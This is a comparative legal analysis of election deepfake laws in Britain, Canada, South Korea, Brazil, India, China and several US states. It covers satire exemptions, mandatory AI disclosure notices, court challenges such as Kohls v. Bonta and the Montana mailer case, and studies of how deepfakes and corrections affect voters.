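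Peers raised that gap in late 2026 during debates on the Representation of the People Bill. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, seemed to withdraw. Several peers wanted a ban on AI fakes of politicians. Mortimer reports that the government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. That is a good reason not to make platforms filter such videos automatically, but a weaker reason not to punish the person who made one, since prosecutors could call the politician to testify that the event never happened.

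The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, is developing an AI system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The candidate would then have to respond to the fake. This is state-assisted counterspeech, and Judge Mendez faulted California for not trying something like it before imposing a ban.

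### Canada

Canada reached a result much like *Alvarez* twenty years earlier. Ernst Zündel had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and a jury convicted him of spreading news that he knew was false and that was likely to injure "a public interest." In *R v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the offence by four votes to three.

The majority in Zündel's case held that Canada's Charter protects even deliberate falsehoods, because courts can't always separate them from useful speech. Justice Beverley McLachlin gave the example of a doctor who exaggerates an epidemic to persuade people to get vaccinated. The government therefore had to justify the limit, and it failed. The offence went back to a 1275 English statute that protected powerful nobles from slander, and the majority would not let prosecutors give it a new purpose. The phrase "a public interest" in the offence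 could also mean almost anything. But two years earlier the same court had upheld a separate crime of wilfully promoting hatred, which an American court would almost certainly have struck down. Canada could therefore still punish some of what Zündel said, but not merely because it was false.

The second case concerned section 91 of the Canada Elections Act, which prohibited certain false statements about candidates and other political figures. These included claims that a candidate had broken the law or was under investigation, according to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*. In 2019 Parliament deleted the word "knowingly" from the section. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties charity, sued, and Ontario judge Breese Davies struck the section down in February 2021, according to Law Times' *Superior Court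 rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional* (2021).

The government had argued that the offence still required knowledge, so the deletion changed nothing. Davies disagreed. On her reading, a voter who repeated a false rumor in good faith risked the penalties listed by Lawfare, a $50,000 fine or five years in prison. Lawfare's commentator had surveyed Canadian case law a few months earlier and predicted that a challenge would probably fail.

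The government did not appeal, and in June 2021 Parliament restored a knowledge requirement. In the United States, a knowledge requirement did not save the Minnesota law in *281 Care Committee*, which the Eighth Circuit struck down. Davies did not have to decide whether the amended Canadian section would survive, but her objection was to punishing honest mistakes.

Canada also forbids posing as a candidate, a party or an election official with intent to mislead the public, but exempts parody and satire. A fake video of an election director announcing that the polls have closed fits that offence fairly well, though most American laws don't cover it.

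### South Korea

South Korea has one of the strictest election deepfake bans of any democracy. Since early 2024, nobody may use AI-generated sounds, images or video "difficult to distinguish from reality" to campaign in the 90 days before an election (translation from Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions*, 2025). Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

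The ban applies whether or not the content is false, harms anyone or is meant to deceive. Before the 2025 presidential election, the election commission warned that ordinary voters could be punished for posting a realistic AI image of a candidate they supported. The interior minister said in April 2026 that AI campaigning is illegal regardless of whether the materials "are labeled as such," as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026).

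A separate provision increases the penalty for false campaign statements made with deepfakes. In the first case reported to the authorities under that provision, a would-be candidate had circulated a video that made it look as if they were on the cover of *Time* magazine. A court in Ulsan imposed a fine of 2 million won, as 이 (2026) reported on December 3 in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*. California's AB 2839 would not have covered this video, because it flattered the would-be candidate.

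Enforcement in South Korea is growing from a low base. Police investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the June 2026 local elections and sent 26 of them to prosecutors, according to 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. In the 2025 presidential election, they investigated 26 people and sent three to prosecutors. Deepfakes accounted for only about 1 percent of the 8,192 people investigated in 2026, while false statements and other smears accounted for 31 percent.

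South Korea already punishes ordinary campaign lies severely, so its deepfake ban departs less from existing law than a similar ban would in the United States. In July 2026 a court gave former president Yoon Suk-yeol a suspended 18-month sentence for false statements in his 2022 campaign. If the conviction becomes final, his party must repay about 39.7 billion won in campaign costs, according to 뉴스토마토's *윤석열, 선거법 위반 1심서 징역 1년6개월…법원 "선거인 의사결정 침해* (2026). Critics say that trial and appeal courts often disagree about which statements are criminal. Experts quoted in 서울신문's *이현령 비현령” 1·2심 널뛰는 ‘선거법 허위사실공표’…“학력·재산 등 요건 더 명확하게* (2026) would limit the offence to facts that are easy to verify, such as education, career and assets. Judge Mendez made a similar suggestion to California.

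South Korea's Constitutional Court has sometimes protected false speech. In 2010 it struck down a ban on false online messages intended to harm the public interest. A blogger known as Minerva, who had posted a false report about the government's currency policy, brought the case. Like the judges in *Zundel*, the court thought "public interest" was too vague for a criminal law. But in July 2026 it dismissed, without considering the merits, a complaint against a new law on false and manipulated information, according to *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하* (홍, 2026).

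Open Net Korea, a digital-rights group, filed its complaint against the deepfake ban in October 2025. A more recent ruling helps its argument. On November 26, 2026, the Constitutional Court struck down as disproportionate an old ban on distributing documents that might influence an election during the 180 days before the vote (장, 2026, *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다*). The current 120-day version remains in force. The deepfake ban is shorter and covers less material, but the government would struggle to explain why it needs to punish someone who clearly labels a fake.

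The AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is much milder. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so and label its output. Realistic fakes need a clearly recognizable notice, though artistic works may display it in a way that does not spoil them. These duties fall on AI businesses rather than their users, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A voter who posts a video during a campaign can still commit a crime even if the video carries the label this law requires.

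### Brazil

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court wrote the country's deepfake ban. The court runs elections, issues regulations for them and judges the resulting disputes. Three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Federal Court, which makes the final rulings on constitutional questions.

In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a person, whether living, dead or fictional, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consents. A candidate who breaks it can lose the right to run or, after the election, the office. Other AI-generated campaign material must carry a label.

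For the October 2026 general election, the court added a blackout barring campaigns from circulating new AI-generated material showing a candidate, even if labeled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Unlike the months-long bans in California and Hawaii, the blackout covers only the days when there is least time for a correction, but the court also kept its broader ban.

Brazil's constitution forbids "all censorship" of a political, ideological or artistic kind, so it is unclear whether the country's deepfake ban is valid. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court unanimously struck down a law that stopped broadcasters from using edited audio or video to ridicule candidates. That ruling should protect an obvious parody made with AI, even though the ban does not expressly exempt satire.

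The same judges have been much less protective of false claims about the voting system. In October 2022, days before the presidential runoff, they refused to suspend a regulation that let the electoral court order platforms to remove such claims within two hours. The court could also extend an order to identical posts without a new complaint. Supporters say only a body with these powers can act quickly enough during a campaign. But anyone who objects to a removal must first take the objection to the electoral court, which wrote the rule, and any appeal goes to a court that shares some of its judges.

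### India

In 2023 India's government amended its internet rules to let an official fact-check unit flag content about "the business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. Platforms that left flagged content up risked losing their protection from liability for what users posted.

Kunal Kamra, a comedian who often mocks the government, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court along with several media organizations. The two judges who heard the case split in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel sided with Kamra, objecting that the government would be judging claims about itself. A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie that September, and the court struck down the amendment. He held that falsity is not one of the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech, and that citizens have no "right to the truth" that the state could enforce by restricting other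 people's speech. He also found the word "misleading" too vague.

New rules on AI took effect on February 20, 2026. They cover artificially made or altered audio and images that look authentic and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, but not routine editing. Platforms and AI services must label this material prominently and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata that identifies its source. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and then check the answer. The final rules dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover a tenth of the image.

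The labels are easier to defend than the fact-check unit was, because they don't require an official to judge whether a claim about the government is true. The removal deadline is more troubling, because platforms must now take down unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36. That is too little time to seriously contest a notice, and a platform that misses the deadline risks losing its protection from liability. Officials must say that the content is illegal, not just false, but a minister embarrassed by a satirical video could call it defamatory.

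Indian courts have not consistently resisted government pressure on platforms to remove content. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted government notices as a basis for removal, as long as they stayed within the constitution's listed grounds for restricting speech. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to an official portal that sends such notices, partly because Article 19 protects only citizens and X is a foreign company. Users can still sue over removed posts, but platforms have little reason to leave posts up until a court rules.

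### China

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, are technically similar to the European and Indian rules. AI services must add visible labels to realistic output and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Separate rules from 2022 forbid using AI to make or spread fake news, and officials decide what counts as fake. Article 35 of the constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. Only the national legislature and its standing committee can supervise enforcement of the constitution, so a person punished for a true but unwelcome video cannot bring a constitutional free speech claim before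 an independent court.

### Where the differences come from

Constitutional wording explains less than one might expect, since China's guarantee of free speech is worded as broadly as most. The wording mattered most in India, where the constitution lists the only permitted grounds for restricting speech, so Chandurkar could reject falsity as a ground without weighing its harms. It also matters in Britain, where a law that violates Article 10 stays in force until Parliament changes it.

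The test has more effect on what a government can do after it loses. Under proportionality, Canada could try to save its election law by restoring a knowledge requirement, whereas Minnesota's law already had one and lost. A Korean court can ask whether a 90-day ban is too long or should exempt labeled fakes, while an American court would probably reject the whole ban. But governments can still lose under proportionality. In *Zundel* and the Minerva ruling, courts struck down broad bans on falsehood for reasons most American judges would accept.

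For a person who posts a video, the biggest difference between countries is often who decides that it is false or unlawful, and how quickly. A British or Canadian prosecutor has to prove a criminal case in court, usually long after the post has spread. Brazil's electoral court can have a false claim about voting removed within hours under a rule it wrote itself, and an Indian official can give a platform three hours to remove a post without asking a judge. India's labeling rules look much like China's, but in India the comedian Kunal Kamra was able to challenge the government's fact-check unit in court and win.

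## Whether a law can separate satire from deception

Most legislatures that restrict deepfakes say they want to leave satire alone. This is difficult because satire often works by seeming real for a moment. A good parody copies the voice and layout of its target, and the audience gets the joke when it notices something is wrong.

Anthony Novak's case shows that satire and deception can be hard to separate even without AI. In 2016 he made a Facebook page that looked like the Parma, Ohio, police department's and posted absurd announcements, including a job notice that strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. He deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake, and when the police posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his own page. Eleven people called the police about the page. The police arrested Novak, and a jury acquitted him.

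Novak then sued the officers. In 2019, a federal appeals court wrote that parody is protected even if it confuses a few people. Three years later it ended his lawsuit, partly because no earlier case had clearly protected deleting the comments or copying the warning. Both acts kept the joke going but also made readers more likely to be fooled.

### *Hustler v. Falwell* and the reasonable reader

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied a Campari ad campaign in which celebrities discussed their "first time" with the drink. The parody was an invented interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known preacher, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. In small print at the bottom of the page, the magazine told readers not to take it seriously.

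Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award without dissent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited the long history of savage political cartoons and warned that if jurors could punish "outrageous" speech, they might punish views they disliked. A public figure can recover for emotional distress caused by such a parody only by proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

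Courts therefore ask what a reasonable reader would take as fact, even if a few readers are confused. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court protected a newspaper's invented story about a judge who jailed a six-year-old over a book report, although some readers had believed it.

The preposterous story, the small-print disclaimer, and the magazine itself were all clues to *Hustler*'s readers that they were looking at a parody. A photorealistic clip can lose most of its clues when someone reposts it without the original caption or the satirical outlet's name, while the face and voice still seem authentic. Viewers then have only the content to judge by, which may not be enough because real politicians also say strange things.

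Christopher Kohls's mock Harris ad lost its parody label when Elon Musk reposted it. Minnesota's deepfake law therefore did not threaten Kohls but could threaten Mary Franson, who had shared Musk's post. The same video could be a parody on one account and an illegal deepfake on another. That seems fair to the original satirist, but it is harder on people who share a clip without knowing that it once had a label.

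The usual state-of-mind rules don't fit satire well either. AB 2839 required malice, meaning the speaker knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But a satirist always knows the event never happened. In *Isaacks*, the Texas court instead asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly disregarded, that readers could reasonably take the story as fact. A deepfake law using this test would protect a satirist who expected people to get the joke, but could still punish someone who removed a label hoping to fool voters. The election deepfake laws that judges have blocked in California, Hawaii and Montana did not include this test.

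### California's parody label

California's AB 2839 exempted satire if it carried a notice that the material had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. On a video, the notice had to stay up throughout. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, nevertheless attributes the defeats of the California and Hawaii laws to their failure to exempt satire.

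California argued that the plaintiffs did not need the exemption because nobody would mistake their parodies for authentic records. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in a 2025 ruling. The plaintiffs had used AI to copy the voices of Harris, Newsom and Senator Elizabeth Warren, and ordinary people had believed some of the videos were real. A cautious satirist would therefore add the label to avoid being sued.

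The state also compared the label to the disclosures that campaign finance laws require, which courts review less strictly. Mendez replied that satirists work in a creative setting, where words the state adds intrude on the work itself. He added that under Ninth Circuit precedent, even a pure transparency rule gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

The rule on label size made the case easier because, as Mendez found, the label would often fill the entire screen, making the videos impossible in practice. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected a health warning that would have covered 20 percent of a soda advertisement, even though advertising normally gets less protection than political satire.

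Mendez also claimed more broadly that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke." That is less certain, since Kohls labeled his own video as parody and it still found a huge audience. *Hustler* printed a disclaimer too. But Kohls and *Hustler* chose the wording and placement themselves. A comedian with that choice can put the disclaimer in a caption or save it for the end, but AB 2839 required it on screen from the first frame.

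California asked Mendez to strike only the size rule and keep the rest of the exemption. He refused. With the main ban gone, satirists would have had to label their work, while people who set out to deceive voters would not. In his 2024 order, Mendez had suggested a separate rule for audio-only messages might survive, but he now rejected that too because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. He criticized the state for singling out some speakers instead of requiring labels on deceptive media generally. A general rule would avoid that criticism, but it would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

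AB 2839's exemption failed because it required satirists to use the state's words or stay silent. An exemption without that requirement would avoid the problem, and Montana had already written one.

### The Montana mailers

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, exempts any deepfake that "constitutes satire or parody," whether or not it is labeled. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025), the law covers people and groups "working in an official election capacity," a phrase the section does not define. Within 60 days of the start of voting, they may not sponsor anything they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot.

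A sponsor can avoid the ban by adding a notice. The notice must say that artificial intelligence has significantly edited the item and that the item "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." A printed notice must be in bold type of at least 12 points. A video notice must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height, far less than California's label would often have occupied. An audio notice must last at least eight seconds.

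Monforton and Schulman (2026), writing for the law's challengers, describe its other provisions in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Content counts as a deepfake only if its maker meant to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter." A candidate or party can sue for up to $10,000 without proving actual damage. Candidates can also complain to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, whose investigations can lead to civil penalties or criminal prosecution.

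Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, ran a political committee called Accountability in State Government. Before the June 2026 primary, it sent mailers attacking other Republicans. Two used real photographs of candidates Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, altered to show them holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. Those mailers accused them of funding a "woke agenda" because they had voted for an annual bill that gives grants to museums, orchestras and other arts groups. A third mailer showed Llew Jones with a gas pump with fuel priced at an "arm" and a "leg."

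The mailer's accusation about the arts grants was unfair, regardless of the pictures. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that the 2023 bill passed 95 to 5 in the state House and 37 to 12 in the Senate, and that Bartel voted for it. But SB 25, the deepfake law, did not address the accusation, so a committee could have legally printed the same attack beside an unaltered photograph.

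Three legislative candidates filed complaints. Carlson made the best argument for the law. She told Drew that it required people only to disclose that they had altered her photograph, and did not forbid them to alter it or to lie about her. She called altering a person's picture without disclosing it "a form of identity theft."

Bartel and his committee sued on May 6. Attorney General Austin Knudsen argued that they had nothing to fear because the mailers clearly counted as satire. The plaintiffs replied in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) that the law does not define satire and that several legislators had obviously read it differently. Knudsen had borrowed a definition from copyright law, under which a parody imitates something for comic effect or ridicule. Bartel said he had meant to criticize voting records, which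 might or might not fit that definition. He needed a credible threat of enforcement to stay in court, so his lawyers had to argue that the mailers might not legally count as satire.

On August 20, the day before the hearing, Commissioner Chris Gallus conceded in a declaration to the court that the pictures were "humorous or outlandish images" that criticized votes and fell "squarely" within definitions of satire. He said he would dismiss all three complaints. Bartel's lawyer Adam Schulman, quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), complained that a citizen should not need months of proceedings and a lawsuit to learn that "he is free to ridicule politicians."

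He had a point, because Carlson had filed her complaint on April 20, and the exemption took four months to protect mailers about a primary that was already over. Gallus also wrote that he needed no further facts to decide, which makes the delay harder to excuse. An unconditional exemption is better for satirists than California's, but they must still wait for an official to agree that their work is satire.

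Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch, she held that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute. She then found that SB 25 discriminated by viewpoint and, like the California and Hawaii laws, failed strict scrutiny.

The viewpoint problem came from the definition of a deepfake. Monforton and Schulman argued that the law allowed fake pictures of President Trump praying or playing professional football, which might help him, but not one of him in a fascist's uniform. This argument is weaker than it was against AB 2839, because Montana's law also covered fakes meant to "otherwise deceive a voter," which could include a flattering picture. But according to the plaintiffs' reply, Knudsen did not dispute that the law was viewpoint-based. To avoid this problem, a state could drop the clause about injuring reputations and rely on the intent to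 deceive.

The preliminary injunction stops the attorney general and the commissioner from policing the AI advertisements of Bartel and his committee, and it lets them send the mailers they had planned for the November election (Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). Watters limited the protection to them, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a government policy for people who have not sued. A rival committee that sent out similar pictures could still face a complaint, although Gallus's declaration would help it argue that the pictures were satire.

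### The case for notices on political advertisements

Knudsen's best argument was that voters already see compulsory notices on political advertisements, and that the Supreme Court has upheld them. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld a federal rule requiring television advertisements to name whoever was responsible for them. The group behind the case had objected that the spoken notice would take up four seconds of each of its advertisements, two of which lasted only ten seconds.

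The Court upheld the notices by eight votes to one. It applied exacting scrutiny, which is milder than strict scrutiny and requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest. The majority reasoned that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking to them about a candidate, and that a notice does not stop anyone from speaking.

*Citizens United* weakens one objection to Montana's law. Monforton and Schulman argued that an eight-second spoken notice could take up more than half of a short radio advertisement. That would be a heavy burden, but the Supreme Court upheld the notice requirement in *Citizens United* even though the notice took up 40 percent of the shortest advertisements.

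Their better argument concerned the wording of Montana's notice, which comments on the message itself. A "paid for by" notice identifies the sponsor and helps voters trace campaign money. One of Bartel's planned mailers stated that a senator had voted to raise the gas tax, and the law would have made him add that the mailer showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." A careful reader would see that the notice referred to the picture, but a voter sorting the mail might think Bartel was withdrawing his claim about the tax.

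Other states have chosen plainer wording. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to use the notice "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" (WashU Law, *Political Media*). The notice describes how the ad was made without accusing the sponsor of lying. California's disclosure requirement for candidates and committees remained law when Mendez first blocked AB 2839 (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). Tennessee's 2026 law goes further in one way by requiring a notice on political ads made entirely or partly with generative AI (State and Federal Communications, 2026).

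MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on AI-generated election content as of July 2026, including some whose laws courts have blocked. The count was 28 in January, when Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* found that most of the laws exempted material with a disclosure. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists new laws since then in Maine, Vermont, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana, although Tennessee may already have had a rule that affected political deepfakes.

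The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI notices to the disclaimers that campaigns already have to include. The comparison works best for a neutrally worded notice on a registered committee's paid advertisement, and much less well for one on a video posted by a comedian. The committee already has to identify itself, and the notice applies without anyone having to decide whether the advertisement is deceptive or damaging.

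But neutral wording does not guarantee that a court will apply the milder test. Mendez refused to apply it to AB 2839's parody label, and his reasoning about transparency rules was broad enough to cast doubt on notices on serious advertisements too. A state would answer that *Citizens United* concerned election advertising. It would also have to explain why voters need to know that a committee used AI, which is easy when the advertisement contains a fabricated speech but hard when software has only replaced a cloudy sky. A rule as broad as Tennessee's avoids arguments about what is deceptive, but it also puts notices on many harmless advertisements.

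### The limit set by *McIntyre*

A government can't justify requiring a notice just by showing that voters might want the information. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets at a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio, urging people to vote against a school tax. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." Ohio fined her $100 because its law required campaign literature to give the name and address of the person responsible.

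The Supreme Court sided with McIntyre, seven votes to two, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It treated an author's name as part of a leaflet's content, so the author may leave it out. Ohio said its rule was meant to prevent fraud and libel, but the rule also covered true leaflets, and the state had other laws against false campaign statements. The Court distinguished McIntyre's leaflets from campaign spending that a state may require people to report.

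The dissent noted that every state except California had some version of Ohio's rule, and Monforton and Schulman used this point against Montana. Since Ohio's rule was struck down despite similar laws in nearly 50 states, having laws in 31 states will not protect an AI notice requirement from being struck down.

| Notice | Who must include it | What it discloses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's name-and-address rule | Anyone distributing campaign literature | The author or sponsor | Unconstitutional as applied to McIntyre's leaflets |
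| Federal "responsible for" notice | Outside groups running election advertisements on television | The sponsor | Upheld in *Citizens United* |
| AB 2839's parody label | Anyone distributing realistic election satire | That someone manipulated the item as satire or parody | Struck down |
| Montana's SB 25 | Sponsors of deepfakes meant to injure a reputation or deceive voters | AI editing, and that the content falsely appears authentic or truthful | Blocked for one committee and its treasurer |
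| California's AB 2355 | Political committees | AI generation or alteration | Not at issue in *Kohls v. Bonta* |

Bartel's position falls between McIntyre's and Citizens United's. He paid for mailers through a political committee, so he could hardly claim the same anonymity as McIntyre, a parent with a home computer. But Montana required him to comment on his own message, which is a greater intrusion than requiring him to name a sponsor. A person who makes a meme at home and posts it for free has a stronger claim than Bartel did, because an AI notice would force that person to add words to a personal political statement.

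The safest law would therefore require a short, neutral disclosure only on paid advertisements by campaigns and committees, with no special label for jokes. It would not affect most satirists, but it would also miss many of the fakes that worry legislators, including anonymous clips that nobody paid to distribute. It would probably not have covered Musk's unlabeled repost of the Harris video, because that was an ordinary post and not a paid advertisement.

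## What studies show about deepfakes, corrections and labels

Requiring a short notice on paid campaign advertisements would burden little speech, but a state would still have to show that the notice does some good. Disputes over deepfake laws often depend on such facts, and judges have so far had limited evidence about them.

The amount of proof a state needs depends on the test the court applies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's limits on violent video games and objected that the state's studies showed a correlation between the games and aggression, not a causal link. A researcher California relied on had also found effects of about the same size from violent television, which the law did not restrict. The *Central Hudson* test requires less proof, but under *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) the state must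 still show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce the harm to a material degree.

### Counting deepfakes in elections

AI-made political advertising became common in the United States in 2026. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, had found at least $19.7 million of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September 4, it had identified at least 164 such ads costing just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). A week after the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads.

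These figures count ads that use AI, whether or not they deceive, and the Wesleyan count includes ads in which AI only enhanced the picture. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for fakes in the advertising they already track, so they could have missed a fake that nobody recognized. They call their total an undercount. It also leaves out ordinary social media posts, such as those that spread Christopher Kohls's mock Harris ad. The comparison with 2024 means little, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on AI ads that year.

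Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed cases from around the world that WIRED magazine had collected that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and they thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

None of these counts shows that a deepfake changed an election result. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported in late October that researchers had identified more than 200 AI-made ads but that their effect on the election was still unknown. In a PolitiFact article on the AI ads about James Talarico, an expert feared that candidates would have to spend their time answering false stories. That burden is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

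A state could use the counts to show that the problem it is regulating is real. The counts would not prove harm, and the partisan imbalance could hurt the state's case. Even an evenhanded law would have applied mostly to one party's advertising in 2026, and challengers would cite that as a reason to distrust the officials enforcing it.

### Whether a fake video deceives more people than a written lie

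California's expert in *Kohls v. Bonta* was R. Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech (not the Xavier Alvarez of the medal case). He cited three experiments on political deepfakes: *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber and colleagues, 2020); *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020); and *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025). The plaintiffs' expert was John Ayers, a public health researcher at the University of California San Diego who has studied online corrections. In *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, he reviewed the same three experiments and concluded that they did not support the state.

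| Experiment | Participants | The fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobber and colleagues | 278 people in the Netherlands | A Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion | Viewers rated the politician 4.31 on a 7-point scale, against 4.62 among people who did not see the fake; views of his party did not differ |
| Vaccari and Chadwick | 2,005 people in Britain | Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump | Viewers were no more likely to believe Obama had said it than people who also saw the trick explained, but they were more often unsure |
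| Barari and colleagues | About 5,700 Americans | An invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren | 42 percent rejected the idea that the video was fake, against 44 percent for an audio version and 42 percent for text |

Ayers pointed out that the Dutch viewers still rated the politician above the midpoint of the scale. But the experiment was designed to test how much the fake changed their ratings, and a drop of about 0.3 points after one viewing could matter in a close race. The study's weaknesses are that it was small, used a single unusually offensive clip, and measured responses right after viewing.

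In the British study, everyone saw some version of the Obama fake, so the researchers could not compare viewers with people who had never seen it. Ayers fairly criticized the question, arguing that "I don't know" was the right answer because nobody knows everything Obama has said in private. Still, the explanation left fewer people unsure, which is modest evidence that a correction works when viewers receive it with the fake.

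The Warren experiment is the most useful of the three because it is the largest and compares different media directly. It supports the state's claim that fakes deceive people, since more than two in five participants did not think the video was fake. But it undermines the claim that video is especially dangerous, because participants felt about equally cool toward Warren whether they learned of the scandal through video (41.9 on a 100-point scale), audio (42.4) or text (42.7).

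That result makes deepfake laws harder to defend under strict scrutiny, because a state that bans a fake video but permits an equally convincing written story has to explain the difference. The comparison with television hurt California in *Brown* for the same reason. Under *Central Hudson*, a state has more freedom to address one part of a problem at a time, so the same result would be less of a problem for a rule on, for example, fake celebrity endorsements in product advertising.

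All three experiments used fakes that are now several years old, and video generators have improved greatly since then. People were already bad at spotting fakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants and found that people identified real and fake media correctly about 56 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. No published study appears to have repeated the Warren comparison with the kind of video a campaign could make in 2026, and a state defending a new law would benefit from commissioning such a study.

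The three experiments also measured beliefs and attitudes, not votes. Researchers know more about AI-written arguments, which can shift opinions at least as much as arguments by non-experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a state has no reason to punish anyone for deception when an AI-written argument is honest.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test the effect that Chesney and Citron had described. Participants learned about a politician's real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but had no clear effect on those who had watched a video of it.

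So at the time of these experiments, people still trusted video enough to disbelieve the denial. That trust may have weakened as realistic fakes have become common. Barari and colleagues also found that party loyalty distorted people's judgments of genuine clips, which suggests that many voters are ready to call an embarrassing video of their own candidate fake.

Public warnings about deepfakes may add to the problem. *Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which a general warning did not help people identify deepfakes but did make them doubt real political videos.

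The liar's dividend is a weak justification for a ban under strict scrutiny. The harm comes from a politician falsely denying that a real recording is genuine, and none of the election deepfake laws discussed so far punishes that. The state would have to argue that a ban would make fakes rarer and that rarer fakes would make false denials less believable, but no study has tested either step. California's plan to require camera and phone manufacturers to offer hidden labels on genuine recordings from 2028 fits the problem better because a journalist could use the label to refute the denial, though whether voters would believe the journalist is also untested.

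### The rival experts in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Professor Alvarez mainly argued that corrections cannot keep up with political deepfakes. According to the California Attorney General's summary of his declaration, these deepfakes often spread faster than accurate information, and a single one can get hundreds of millions of views. They also circulate through encrypted messages and private groups, where outsiders may never see them. Alvarez added that they are "sticky" even for viewers who know they are fake, and that the beliefs they create resist correction. He cited the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which then held more than 800 examples, as evidence that the problem was growing.

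According to Ayers, Alvarez called milder remedies such as warnings and corrections "promising" but said it was unclear how anyone could deploy them across a state the size of California. Ayers replied that Alvarez had said in a 2022 video that automated tools he was developing could be deployed "at scale very quickly."

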